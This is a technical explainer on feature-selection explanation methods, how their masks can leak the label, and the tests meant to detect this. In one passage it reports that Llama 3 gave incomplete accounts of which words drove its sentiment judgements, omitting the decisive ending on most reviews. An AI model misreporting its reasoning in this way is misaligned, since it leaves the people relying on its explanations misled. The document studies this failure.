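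Comparing accuracy with the judge's can also fail to reveal leakage. On Syn4, L2X kept the switch feature in only 24% of samples, but the judge classified its masked samples correctly 68.4% of the time, compared with 67.1% for L2X's own prediction network, so the comparison would not reveal any leakage. For INVASE on the same data, accuracy fell from 71.3% with its own prediction network to 66.8% with the judge, so the test detected leakage, but only by a small margin.

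### Why retraining a judge misses the code

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to address a different problem, that a model trained only on complete samples can behave erratically when features are missing. ROAR therefore trains a new model on samples with features removed. Jethani and colleagues point out that the new model can learn the code if it trains on a leaky method's masked samples. For L2X, it would receive 60,000 single pixels, each paired with the right digit, and could learn what the positions mean just as the original prediction network did.

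Puli and colleagues describe a version of ROAR in which the new model receives only the features that the method did *not* select. A selection scores well if the new model can't predict the label from these features, since that should mean the selection included everything useful. They show that this version fails too, using three fair bits, a, b and c. The label y equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. A leaky rule selects a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and never selects c. The remaining features are c and the bit that does not matter for that sample, which together contain no information about y, so ROAR gives the leaky rule its best possible score. FRESH, a similar test that deletes the selected features instead of masking them, also gives it the best possible score.

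The three bits also allow a comparison between EVAL-X and a judge retrained on the kept features. These are the cross-entropies in bits that ideal judges would get, where lower is better:

| Features kept | EVAL-X judge | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| c and the bit that it points to | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Only the bit that c points to (leaky) | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Always a | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Always c | 1.00 | 1.00 |

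The retrained judge learns that a visible a means c = 1, so it assigns 90% probability to the label matching a. The EVAL-X judge assigns only 70%, because the label depends on b instead half of the time. This lower probability reflects the missing information, but the EVAL-X judge still ranks the leaky rule above the two honest rules that show one feature.

Puli and colleagues call a test a *weak detector* if the explanation with the best possible score never encodes, and a *strong detector* if every non-encoding explanation scores better than every encoding one. ROAR and FRESH are neither, and EVAL-X is only a weak detector. Weak detection offers little protection when users limit the number of features. If they allow just one of the three bits, the leaky rule ties for the best EVAL-X score.

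Puli and colleagues propose a fourth test, STRIPE-X, which they prove to be a strong detector when the penalty is large enough. It takes the EVAL-X score and subtracts α times the information that the choice of features gives about the label beyond what their values give. For the leaky rule above, this information is 0.147 bits. With α = 20, which Puli and colleagues use in all their experiments, the penalty raises the rule's cross-entropy from 0.64 to about 3.6. An explanation that doesn't leak can't have a cross-entropy above 1.00, the uncertainty in the label, so a higher value indicates leakage.

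Puli and colleagues also tried the tests on images made from photographs of cats and dogs, in which a colored patch decides which of two animals sets the label. EVAL-X gave −0.41 to a leaky rule that hid the color and −0.61 to an honest rule that always showed the same patch, where higher is better. STRIPE-X ranked the honest rule higher, giving it −0.61 and the leaky rule −0.87. However, STRIPE-X depends on several learned models, and the researchers acknowledge that errors in those models can make an honest explanation look leaky when α is large.

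*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) also shows how easy the tests are to fool, using explanations of film reviews built to deceive EVAL-X. One method picks the words in a review that are most typical of the label a model has predicted. If the model has labelled a mixed review positive, for example, the method can pick out its few words of praise, and a judge given only those words will also predict positive. The explanations had between 10 and 100 words, and at every length the judge's scores stayed within 10% of the ordinary ones, the limit for raising an alarm. This does not contradict Puli and colleagues' proof, which covers only the best possible explanation and an ideal judge. Another method in the paper queries the judge itself until it finds a single word that produces the desired label.

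ROAR also has a weakness unrelated to codes. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) shows that explanations containing less information about a model can get better ROAR scores. Simple processing that ignores the model often improved the scores too, apparently because blurry explanations tend to score better.

Leakage can also occur without a trained gating network. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 for the sentiment of short film reviews and the words that had mattered. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, then ended with either a neutral phrase or an instruction to swap the two adjectives. The prompt told the model to list every word on which it had based its selection. On more than 70% of the reviews, the model listed the right adjective but left out the ending, which determined the right choice. The explanations scored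 −2.78 on STRIPE-X, well below −0.69, the minimum for explanations without leakage.

### Does LSPIN leak?

Yang and colleagues found that masking the digit images with LSPIN raised the accuracy of k-means clustering from about 55% to over 96%. The gain could come from informative pixels or from masks that reveal the digit. The results for other methods support the second explanation. L2X, which can encode a digit in one pixel, reached 89.6% in the same test, while INVASE, which selected nearly the same pixels for every digit, reached only 43.0%. Masks that vary with the digit therefore seem to help clustering a great deal, whether or not the pixels themselves are informative. Yang and colleagues count LSPIN's diversity score of 99.8 in its favor, but masks that encode the digit would also keep different pixels for different digits.

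They suspect leakage in TabNet because it predicts digits well while selecting many black pixels. LLSPIN, L2X and REAL-X mostly select bright pixels, which looks more sensible but doesn't rule out leakage. LSPIN and L2X remove a pixel by multiplying it by zero, which changes the input only if the pixel's value is non-zero, so a mask that encoded the answer would use bright pixels too. Two checks would help settle the question. The first is to run k-means on the masks alone, with every kept pixel set to 1, and the second is to give LSPIN's masked images to an EVAL-X model, preferably one trained on small subsets.

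On the artificial datasets, there is better evidence that LSPIN keeps the switch feature, x11, than that INVASE or L2X does. Yang and colleagues describe x11 in their appendix as shared by both groups of samples, so they count it as relevant for every sample in their answer key. Under the Syn4 rule, an average of four of the 11 features (36%) are therefore relevant, compared with three (27%) if the switch is left out. LSPIN fully opened 37% of its gates on the test samples, and its F1 score was 0.98. A method that always dropped the switch could not have scored above about 0.86, so LSPIN must have kept it nearly every time. Its loss does not rule out the omission that Ellinson and colleagues describe, so this result may depend on how training went.

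LLSPIN's result on the same data is more suspicious. It was right 80.5% of the time with about one open gate per sample, while always guessing the more common label would be right about 55% of the time. When x11 is negative, the label depends on the sign of x1 · x2, and neither x1 nor x2 alone gives any information about that sign. A linear formula that used only the value of one feature per sample, and nothing about which feature was selected, could hardly close most of the gap between 55% and 100%, so the pattern of gates probably supplied much of the answer.

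## Methods that try to stop the choice from revealing the answer

The mask can reveal the answer only if the gating network can compute the answer from the full sample and the prediction network can learn to decode the mask. REAL-X, by Jethani and colleagues, prevents this decoding by training the prediction network on random masks. SUWR, by Oosterhuis and colleagues, shows the gating network only the features it has already selected. Hide&Seek, by Ellinson and colleagues, and LEX, by Senetaire and colleagues, replace each removed feature with a plausible random value, so the prediction network can't see which features were removed.

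### REAL-X: a prediction network trained on random masks

In L2X and INVASE, the prediction network learns from the masks that the gating network produces. In REAL-X it learns from random ones. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of samples with their labels.
2. For each sample, flip a fair coin for every feature and hide those that come up tails. Update the prediction network to predict the label from the rest.
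3. Run the gating network on the same samples and draw masks from its probabilities.
4. Compute the prediction network's cross-entropy on these masks, add λ for each feature kept, and use the total to update the gating network only.

If the gating network kept a certain corner pixel for every 7, the prediction network would have no examples from which to learn that keeping this pixel signals a 7. With enough data, the prediction network learns p(y | x_S) for every subset S, as the EVAL-X model does, because both are trained the same way. The prediction network can also be trained first and the gating network afterwards, which Jethani and colleagues found works about as well.

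Step 4 needs a gradient through random masks. INVASE reduces the noise in its score-function gradient by subtracting a baseline's loss, which doesn't depend on the mask. REAL-X uses REBAR, which subtracts the loss for a softened copy of the same mask, with values between 0 and 1. The two losses are usually close, so less noise remains. Because the copy depends on the mask, subtracting its loss would bias the estimate, so REBAR corrects for this with ordinary gradients through the soft copies.

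BASE-X, the jointly trained method, uses the same gradient and penalty as REAL-X, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the random masks:

| | REAL-X | BASE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Switch feature kept, Syn4 / Syn5 / Syn6 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 35% / 25% / 27% |
| False discovery rate, Syn4 / Syn5 / Syn6 | 10.7% / 6.3% / 2.6% | 1.3% / 1.6% / 1.1% |
| Digits, own prediction network | 93.8% | 92.8% |
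| Digits, EVAL-X judge | 86.7% | 56.9% |
| Radiologists' average rank (1 is best) | 1.08 | 2.29 |

The last row shows the average rank radiologists gave each method's chest X-ray explanations, based on whether the selected blocks gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X's average of 1.08 means it came first, or tied for first, on nearly every image. Its selections followed the edges of the heart, where a doctor would look.

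The judge's score is weaker evidence, because the judge is trained on the same kind of random masks as REAL-X's prediction network. REAL-X therefore trains its gating network to do well on almost the same test that the judge applies. With perfect training, the judge and the prediction network would compute the same function and score the same. The seven-point gap on the digits suggests that the gating network has learned to pick subsets that its own prediction network happens to handle well.

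REAL-X's false discovery rates are higher than BASE-X's, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to training on random selections. The rates also vary widely between papers. On Syn4, Jethani and colleagues measured 10.7%, Ellinson and colleagues 15%, and Oosterhuis and colleagues 41.9%. All three groups, however, found that REAL-X kept the switch feature essentially every time.

REAL-X's main practical weakness, which the EVAL-X judge shares, is that random masks almost never keep only a few features when there are many to choose from. With 11 features, half of all random masks keep five or fewer, so the prediction network is often trained on subsets of the right size. With 100 features, the chance of a mask keeping five or fewer is about 6 × 10⁻²³. Ellinson and colleagues tested both feature counts. With 11 features, REAL-X found both relevant features of Syn1 with a false discovery rate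 of 9%. With 100, its F1 score was 48 out of 100. Randomly varying the share of features kept might help, because some training masks would then be very sparse.

The approximation is good for small problems. Jethani and colleagues checked the judge against 2,048 separate models, one trained on each subset of 11 features. On Syn4, REAL-X's selections had an AUROC of 0.774 when evaluated with the judge and 0.798 with the separate models.

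### Why REAL-X can still leak

Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage, but Oosterhuis and colleagues found that it did better on their ten-bit problem than is possible without leakage. The two claims are compatible because random masks stop the prediction network from learning to read the answer from the choice of features, but the gating network can still choose features according to the answer.

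For example, let y be the majority value of three independent fair bits:

1. Given one bit alone, y equals that bit with probability 3/4, because y differs only if both of the other bits disagree with it.
2. A prediction network trained on random masks learns this correctly. If it receives a single 1, it gives y = 1 a probability of 75%.
3. The gating network receives all three bits, so it can compute y and then keep one bit that equals y. There are always at least two to choose from.
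4. The most probable label, according to the prediction network, is now right for every sample.

Always keeping the first bit would give 75% accuracy, the most that any leak-free method keeping exactly one bit could achieve. The prediction network hasn't learned any code, and the 75% probability it gives is correct given one bit. The extra accuracy comes entirely from the gating network's choice of which bit to keep.

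EVAL-X doesn't detect this. Its judge learns from random masks, as REAL-X's own prediction network does, so it also predicts 75% and is right every time. The judge's cross-entropy is 0.42 bits for the leaky choice and 0.81 bits for a fixed bit, so EVAL-X ranks the leaky choice higher. The film-review explanations in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* exploit the same weakness.

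Whether training produces this choice depends on the sparsity penalty. With λ = 0.5 bits per feature, the losses are:

| Bits kept | Cross-entropy | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always the first | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.31 |
| One that equals y | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Two that equal y | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Keeping one bit that equals y gives the lowest total when λ is between 0.42 and 0.58. Below 0.42, the best choice is two bits that equal y, which is the smallest sufficient subset and doesn't leak the label. REAL-X therefore gives a correct answer here when λ is below 0.42, but leaks the label when λ is slightly higher. A user who raises λ to get shorter explanations could easily cause this leak.

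With images, the same thing could happen to a badly written 3 that looks a little like an 8. The gating network could keep only the strokes that look like a 3, and the prediction network would then correctly give 3 a high probability, because such strokes usually belong to a 3. The explanation would omit the part of the image that made the digit hard to classify.

Calibration is one possible check for label leakage. Without leakage, predictions made with 75% confidence should be correct about 75% of the time, but in the example they are all correct. A network can also be underconfident on small subsets because it was trained little on them, so underconfidence alone doesn't prove leakage. Puli and colleagues' STRIPE-X should also detect the leak, since it penalizes any information that the choice adds to the values.

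### SUWR: revealing features in steps

Oosterhuis and colleagues change what the gating network receives. SUWR starts with every feature hidden and processes each new sample as follows:

1. Give the gating network the sample with all unrevealed features masked. At the start this is an empty sample.
2. The gating network outputs a probability of stopping. Draw at random whether to stop.
3. If the process stops, the prediction network makes its prediction from the features revealed so far.
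4. Otherwise, the gating network outputs a probability for each unrevealed feature. Draw one or more of them, reveal their values and return to step 1.
5. After a set number of rounds, T, stop in any case.

Under the previous section's condition for no leakage, the probability of each selection may depend only on the values in that selection. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that SUWR always meets this condition. At the start, nothing is visible, so the probability of each first pick is the same for every sample. Suppose that the probability of reaching some partial mask depends only on the values in it. The next pick also uses only those values, and SUWR then adds the new feature to the mask. The probability of reaching the larger mask therefore depends only on the values in the larger mask, and the same holds for each further step. The decision to stop uses only the values in the final mask,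 so hidden features never influence the selection.

The proof depends on the rule against removing features, because if SUWR could reveal a feature, use its value to pick the next one and then hide it again, the hidden value would have influenced the selection.

This rule also keeps switch features in the mask. In the café example, the temperature determines which drinks matter, so SUWR has to reveal the temperature before it can choose between hot chocolate and iced coffee, and the temperature then stays in the explanation. On Syn4 to Syn6, SUWR kept the switch feature in every sample and consistently learned to reveal it first.

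The guarantee comes from the procedure, so even a poorly trained SUWR model can't leak, though it may pick useless features. The user can therefore choose any training method. Oosterhuis and colleagues sample a full sequence of T picks for each training sample, ignoring the stopping decisions, and weight the loss after each step by the overall probability of stopping there. If the chance of stopping at each step, once reached, is 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the weights are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. The weights are smooth, so the stopping decision can be trained by ordinary gradient descent, and only the choice of features needs the noisier score-function gradient.

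On separate test data, SUWR came close to the best possible predictions. The table shows the AUROC on the three switch datasets. The first row is for a network that receives exactly the relevant features.

| | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant features only | 0.818 | 0.823 | 0.902 |
| SUWR | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.896 |
| INVASE | 0.792 | 0.780 | 0.877 |
| L2X | 0.781 | 0.788 | 0.876 |
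| REAL-X | 0.748 | 0.774 | 0.842 |

The settings favored SUWR somewhat. Oosterhuis and colleagues set T to 4 for Syn2 and Syn3 and to 5 for the switch datasets. These are the largest numbers of relevant features in each, which a user with real data would not know. On Syn4, SUWR's false discovery rate was 20%, the lowest possible for a method that always keeps five features, so SUWR probably used its full budget on most samples. Syn1 is a better test of the stopping decision because T was 4 and only two features matter. SUWR found both, with a false discovery rate of 2.35%.

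SUWR's selection steps also serve as an explanation. When it classified one image of a 3 using patches of pixels, the first three patches ruled out every digit except 3 and 8. The fourth patch was blank, which led SUWR to predict 3. When Oosterhuis and colleagues filled that patch with gray pixels, the prediction changed to 8. The final mask alone would show that the fourth patch mattered, but not that it distinguished 3 from 8.

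### What it costs not to look ahead

In the two-bit example, y = x1 · x2, the smallest sufficient subsets average 1.25 features. SUWR needs an average of 1.5 because it must reveal one bit first, say x1, and then x2 whenever x1 is 1.

The two approaches differ only at the sample (1, 0). A gating network that receives all the features keeps only x2 = 0, while SUWR reveals x1 before it reaches the zero. If SUWR started with x2, it would have the same problem at the sample (0, 1) instead.

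No other leak-free method can do better, if it must always determine y. Let a be the probability of keeping only x1 when x1 is 0, and b the probability of keeping only x2 when x2 is 0. The no-leakage condition makes each of these a fixed number, because a can't depend on x2 and b can't depend on x1. A method that doesn't keep exactly one zero has to keep both bits:

| Sample | Average number of bits kept |
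|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 − a − b |
| (0, 1) | 2 − a |
| (1, 0) | 2 − b |
| (1, 1) | 2 |

The overall average is 2 − (a + b)/2. At (0, 0) both options are possible, so a + b can't exceed 1, and the average can't fall below 1.5.

The gap can widen with more features. If y is the product of ten fair bits, SUWR reveals bits until it finds a zero, which takes about 2.0 bits on average. A gating network that receives all ten needs only about 1.01, because a single zero determines y in all but one of the 1,024 possible samples.

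SUWR makes its first selection without seeing any feature values. Oosterhuis and colleagues acknowledge that this seems counterintuitive but argue that it follows from the definition of leakage. It does little harm when there is a good feature to start with, such as a troponin test for patients with chest pain. In an image, the informative detail may be anywhere, so the first patch is in effect a guess at the location that is most useful on average.

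Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that SUWR can reproduce every possible leak-free method when every combination of feature values can occur. They give partial support but could find a complete solution only for very small problems with two binary features. They show that the claim is false when some combinations never occur. In their example, exactly one of three features is 1 in each sample, and a method keeps only that feature. This selection doesn't leak, because a reader who sees the 1 already knows that the other two features are 0. SUWR can't reproduce this method, because it has to reveal features to find the 1 and keeps any zeros it reveals on the way.

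The loss grows quickly in larger versions of this example. If exactly one of 1,000 genes is abnormal in each patient, a leak-free method could display that gene alone, while SUWR would reveal about 500 genes on average before identifying it.

SUWR is also slower at prediction time, because it runs the gating network once per step, whereas L2X and INVASE run theirs once per sample. For the digits, Oosterhuis and colleagues allowed up to 50 steps. For the clothing images, they had SUWR reveal nine pixels at a time, which takes fewer steps, but the choice of each pixel in a patch can't depend on the values of the other eight. They suggest small, fast gating networks for data with many features. They did not test SUWR on data with anywhere near as many features as a set of 20,000 genes.

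### Hide&Seek: random values in place of gaps

Hide&Seek keeps the joint training that causes the problem in L2X and INVASE but removes the visible gaps. Its gating network, Hide, outputs a mask value m between 0 and 1 for each feature. The prediction network, Seek, receives

z = m · x + (1 − m) · x̂

where x is the feature's real value and x̂ is a value of the same feature from a randomly chosen training sample. If today's hot chocolate sales are 6 and the random day's are 1, a mask value of 0.9 gives 5.5 and a mask value of 0.1 gives 1.5. Ellinson and colleagues liken the mask to a dimmer dial, as opposed to an on/off switch. Every step has a usable slope, so both networks train by ordinary gradient descent.

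INVASE could drop the switch feature because its prediction network treated a missing temperature as a warm day. Hide&Seek prevents this by replacing a dropped temperature with that of a random other day. If half of all days are cold, the replacement for a warm day's temperature is cold half of the time, and the prediction network then uses the wrong formula. Dropping the temperature therefore lowers accuracy.

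The training loss in epoch t out of T is

cross-entropy + (λₜ/d) · (m₁ + … + m_d), with λₜ = (t/T)² · λmax

where d is the number of features. The penalty starts near zero and grows with the square of the time, so the networks first learn to predict and then learn to do without irrelevant features. With the settings for the 11-feature datasets (λmax = 0.3 and 500 epochs), the penalty for fully keeping one feature is 0.007 halfway through training and 0.027 at the end.

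The schedule strongly affects the F1 score. Ellinson and colleagues tried different exponents in place of 2. The average F1 score over Syn1 to Syn6 was 44 with an exponent of 0.5, 83 with 1 and 97 with 2, and it stayed above 95 for exponents up to 5. Some of Hide&Seek's advantage over INVASE may therefore come from the schedule, which INVASE could also use.

Hide&Seek kept the switch feature in 100% of samples in the median run on each of Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6. When Ellinson and colleagues gave every pair of features the same correlation, from 0 to 0.9, it still kept the switch at least 99.4% of the time, and it selected features better than the other methods overall.

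Correlated features are harder for this method to handle because it draws each feature's replacement value separately. A random day's iced coffee sales can appear next to a temperature of 8 °C, and a network that had learned which combinations are normal could recognize the replacement. Ellinson and colleagues argue that learning these combinations is much harder than learning the meaning of a single fixed value such as zero, and the results on the switch feature support their argument.

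They also tested the method on records of 30,000 credit card customers, using strongly correlated features such as the bills from consecutive months. The labels came from the Syn1 to Syn6 formulas, with age as the switch feature, so the relevant features were known. The table shows median F1 scores over 20 runs.

| Dataset | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 99 | 100 | 86 |
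| Syn2 | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| Syn3 | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| Syn4 | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| Syn5 | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| Syn6 | 71 | 62 | 52 |

Hide&Seek did best on all three switch datasets, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected on them were irrelevant, compared with 3% to 4% when the features were independent. It did much worse than INVASE on Syn2. The two methods predicted customers' actual defaults about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.770 for Hide&Seek and 0.771 for INVASE.

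With 89 noise features added to the usual 11, Hide&Seek's F1 on Syn4 was 66. Averaging the masks of ten models, each trained on a random 90% of the features, raised it to 73, compared with 63 for INVASE with its best λ. On Syn6, however, INVASE with its best λ scored 85 and the ten-model average scored 75.

Hide&Seek uses a soft mask and counts a feature as selected if its mask value is above 0.5, so a feature that counts as removed can still pass information to the prediction network. For example, if an independent feature with a variance of 1 has a mask value of 0.4, the value that reaches the network still has a correlation of about 0.55 with the original. In the 11-feature tests, the mask values closely followed the rules that generated the labels. In a test on 572 breast tumors with 100 genes, the average mask value was 0.999 for *ESR1* and 0.951 for *CCNB2*, which earlier studies had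 linked to breast cancer. But the tenth-ranked gene still had an average of 0.68, so the method did not narrow the genes to a short list for a typical patient.

### Matching the data does not rule out leakage

Ellinson and colleagues also argue that leakage is impossible if the masked input z has the same distribution as the original data, because the prediction network then can't distinguish kept values from replaced ones. They say the distributions are guaranteed to match if the masks are hard (0 or 1) and the replacement values come from the distribution of the removed features given the kept ones. In practice, they use the simpler separate draws as an approximation.

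The claim fails in a small example. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits and let Y equal X1, so X2 is independent of the label. The gating network never keeps X1, and it keeps X2 only when X2 equals X1. A fair coin flip replaces each removed bit, which is the correct distribution because X1 and X2 are independent.

| X1 (and Y) | X2 | Kept | Second entry of the masked input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | X2 | 0 |
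| 0 | 1 | nothing | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| 1 | 0 | nothing | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| 1 | 1 | X2 | 1 |

The two entries of the masked input are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The masked input therefore has exactly the same distribution as the original data, so nobody could tell from it which entries are replacements. Yet the second entry equals Y in 75% of cases, while the real X2 equals Y in only 50%. A jointly trained prediction network would learn to use the second entry, and the explanation would list X2 even though it is irrelevant.

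The argument fails because it compares only the distribution of the inputs. Leakage depends on the joint distribution of the masked inputs and the labels, which has changed.

In this example, training would not choose the leaky mask, since keeping X1 gives perfect predictions with a penalty for only one feature. Leaking lowers the loss when the correct answer needs many features. Suppose Y is 1 when an odd number of ten fair bits are 1, and the penalty is 0.09 bits per feature kept. Keeping all ten bits gives perfect predictions and a loss of 0.90. Keeping nothing gives a loss of 1.00. Keeping just one of the bits, and only when it equals Y, gives a cross-entropy of 0.81 and an average penalty of 0.045, for a total loss of about 0.86. The leaky mask therefore has a lower loss than the correct one, even though the masked input again has the same distribution as the data.

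Drawing from the correct conditional distribution doesn't always make the two distributions match, either. If the gating network keeps a fair random bit only when it is 1 and otherwise replaces it with a coin flip, the masked input is 1 75% of the time. The derivation by Ellinson and colleagues treats the set of kept features as fixed, but a gating network chooses it based on the data. They point out this problem for an alternative version of their method that takes replacement values from knockoff copies of the features. That version also did slightly worse, with a true positive rate of 89% on Syn6, compared with 98% for the separate draws.

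Hide&Seek stops the networks from using gaps as a signal, and its near-perfect record on the switch feature shows that this matters in practice. That record is little evidence about other leaks, such as the one in the table above. Running Hide&Seek on the ten-bit problem, where the leak-free limit is known, would test for these leaks more directly.

### LEX: filling in the removed features several times

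LEX (latent variable as explanation), by Senetaire and colleagues, also replaces removed features with random values, but it averages the predicted probabilities over several sets of these values. It first draws a hard mask, then draws each set from a model of how the removed features vary given the kept ones, and runs the prediction network on each completed sample. Statisticians call this multiple imputation.

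Suppose the label y is the majority of three bits and the mask keeps only x1 = 1. The other two bits can be (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability, and the majority is 1 in three of these cases. The average prediction for y = 1 is therefore 75%, the correct probability given x1 alone. This average requires only an ordinary network trained on complete samples, whereas REAL-X has to train a network on every kind of subset.

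Senetaire and colleagues argue that REAL-X's task is hard to learn because it replaces every unselected feature with the same constant. They cite earlier work showing that the ideal prediction function for such inputs can have sudden jumps, which neural networks approximate poorly. When they varied the constant from −10 to 9 on the Syn6 rule, feature selection and accuracy both dropped sharply outside the range from −1 to 1. Jethani and colleagues recommend a marker value outside the data's range, which avoids confusion with real values but seems to make the network harder to train.

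LEX's clearest test for leakage uses pairs of images. Each sample shows a handwritten digit beside a picture of clothing, in random order, and the label is the digit. The clothing picture contains no information about the label, so a method that selects pixels there while still predicting well must be getting information from the mask. The digit's strokes cover about 10% of the pixels in a sample. When the methods had to select about that share, LEX selected fewer pixels from the clothing picture than methods with constant filling, whether those were trained jointly, as in L2X and INVASE, or with random masks, as in REAL-X. LEX's accuracy remained high.

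On the artificial switch datasets, LEX also selected features better than constant filling in most settings once it could keep about as many features as the rule uses. Its results on Syn5 varied more from run to run, though. The features in these datasets are independent and normally distributed, so LEX could draw replacement values from their exact distribution.

The advantage disappeared on photographs. Senetaire and colleagues trained models to decide whether the person was smiling in more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities, and counted selected pixels outside a box around the mouth as errors. They tried two ways of filling in the removed pixels, one of them a neural network trained to complete partly hidden images. Both did about as well as constant filling, in selection and in accuracy. This may be because plausible replacement values are much harder to produce for faces than for independent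 numbers. The task may also have been too easy to separate the methods, since a smile is visible mainly in one place.

LEX has the same gap as REAL-X, because its gating network still receives the complete sample. When y is the majority of three bits, the network can keep a bit that equals y. The averaged prediction then gives the correct label a probability of 75%, so the predicted label is again right every time.

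## How it compares with explanations computed after training, such as LIME and SHAP

A gating network selects features as part of making a prediction. LIME and SHAP take a trained model and one sample, replace some of the sample's features, record how the output changes, and then give every feature a score. Gradient saliency also scores features, but it uses the gradients of the model's output with respect to the features instead of replacing any of them.

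### LIME: a simple model around one sample

LIME works in five steps:

1. Make many copies of the sample and replace a random set of features in each copy.
2. Run the finished model on every copy.
3. Describe each copy by a list of 1s and 0s, where 1 means that the feature kept its original value.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from these lists. Copies closer to the original count for more, and a penalty keeps most weights at zero.
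5. Report the weights as the features' scores.

In the café example, the toy prediction network predicts a profit of 33 for the cold day when it receives all five features. If LIME replaces features with zeros, the network's prediction for each copy of the day is −20 plus the contributions of the features that the copy kept: 4 for temperature, 24 for coffee, 18 for hot chocolate, 3 for iced coffee and 4 for iced tea. LIME's linear fit recovers these five contributions, apart from any shrinkage. Temperature and iced tea therefore get the same score, although the gating network keeps temperature and removes iced tea.

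### SHAP: average contribution over subsets

SHAP uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when it knows only the features in S. With d features, the score of feature *i* is

φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

The sum covers every subset S that does not contain feature *i*, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets of the same size. If we reveal the features one at a time in random order, the score is the average change in the output when we reveal feature *i*.

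Take the product of two fair bits, x1 · x2, as the model and (1, 0) as the sample:

1. With no features known, the average output is 1/4. It is 1/2 given x1 = 1, 0 given x2 = 0, and 0 given both.
2. If x1 comes first, it raises the output by 1/4. If it comes after x2, it changes nothing. Its score is the average, 1/8.
3. If x2 comes first, it lowers the output by 1/4. If it comes after x1, it lowers it by 1/2. Its score is −3/8.
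4. The scores add up to −1/4, the difference between the average output and the output for this sample.

### Gradient saliency

Saliency takes the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature, usually as an absolute value. One backward pass gives all the slopes. For the café network they are 0.5, 2, 3, 3 and 2, whatever the day's sales. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives 4, 24, 18, 3 and 4, the same scores as LIME. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) gives the same formula, weight times value, for the Shapley values of a linear model when zeros replace the removed features.

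The methods give different scores when features interact. The table shows their scores for x1 and x2 under the product rule. The LIME scores are for the case where replacing a bit flips it, all copies have equal weight and there is no penalty.

| Sample | Smallest sufficient subset | LIME | SHAP | Slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | both bits | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/8, 3/8 | 1, 1 |
| (1, 0) | x2 | 1/2, −1/2 | 1/8, −3/8 | 0, 1 |
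| (0, 0) | either bit | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/8, −1/8 | 0, 0 |

At (1, 0), SHAP gives x1 a positive score because knowing only that x1 = 1 makes an output of 1 more likely. A sufficient subset omits x1 because x2 = 0 already determines the output. At (0, 0), both slopes are zero, so saliency gives both features a score of zero. LIME's linear model is only an approximation, and at (1, 1) it predicts 3/4 when the true output is 1.

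### Explaining by removing

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to remove features, what to measure and how to summarize the result. Saliency falls outside the scheme because it removes nothing. These are the entries for the methods compared here:

| Method | How it removes features | What it measures | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
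| LIME, images | default values, such as gray pixels | the prediction | weights of a linear model |
| LIME, tables | random values other than the original | the prediction | weights of a linear model |
| Kernel SHAP | values drawn from other samples | the prediction | Shapley values |
| L2X and REAL-X | a second network that accepts missing features | loss against the full model's output | a subset |
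| INVASE | zeros, with a network trained on missing features | expected loss over the possible labels | a subset |

The way a method removes features can change which ones get credit. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, x3 always equals x1, and the model computes x1 · x2, ignoring x3. For the sample (1, 1, 1), Kernel SHAP, the usual sampling version of SHAP, draws replacement values without regard to the kept ones and gives scores of 3/8, 3/8 and 0. If the replacements instead follow the distribution of the removed features given the kept ones, the scores are 1/6, 5/12 and 1/6, because x3 gives the same information as x1. The first set of scores is better for finding which inputs the model's formula uses, and the second for finding which inputs carry the information. Covert and colleagues prefer the conditional version because only it agrees with the rules of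 probability, but it requires a model of how the features vary together. A gating network may keep either x1 or x3, since they are identical.

LIME's version for tabular data doesn't fully remove a feature. In the two-bit example, a replaced 1 always becomes a 0, so the altered copy still depends on the original value. Covert and colleagues raise this objection to the method in general.

LIME and SHAP show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, so a patient's exercise can get a negative score for heart attack risk. L2X measures how closely the features it keeps reproduce the full model's output, and doesn't show whether each feature raises or lowers the prediction.

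L2X and REAL-X make the same three choices in Covert and colleagues' framework, yet L2X could identify a digit from one pixel, a failure that REAL-X's random masks were meant to prevent. Covert and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods' explanations to how REAL-X trains its second network. The framework treats a method's second network as an estimate of the full model's average output given the kept values. If the network has learned to predict from which features were kept, it estimates something else, so the three choices don't determine whether a method can leak information through its selection.

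### Scores on data with known answers

Ellinson and colleagues ran SHAP and LIME on the Syn1 to Syn6 datasets, applying SHAP to XGBoost and LIME to a neural network. Both methods rank every feature, so the researchers had to set the number to select, as they did for L2X. They set it to five on the switch datasets. INVASE, REAL-X and Hide&Seek determined the number automatically. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false discovery rate, in percent.

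| Dataset | SHAP, 10,000 training samples | SHAP, 1,000,000 | LIME, 10,000 | LIME, 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 64 / 36 | 98 / 2 | 19 / 81 | 24 / 76 |
| Syn2 | 95 / 5 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn3 | 92 / 8 | 100 / 0 | 96 / 4 | 98 / 2 |
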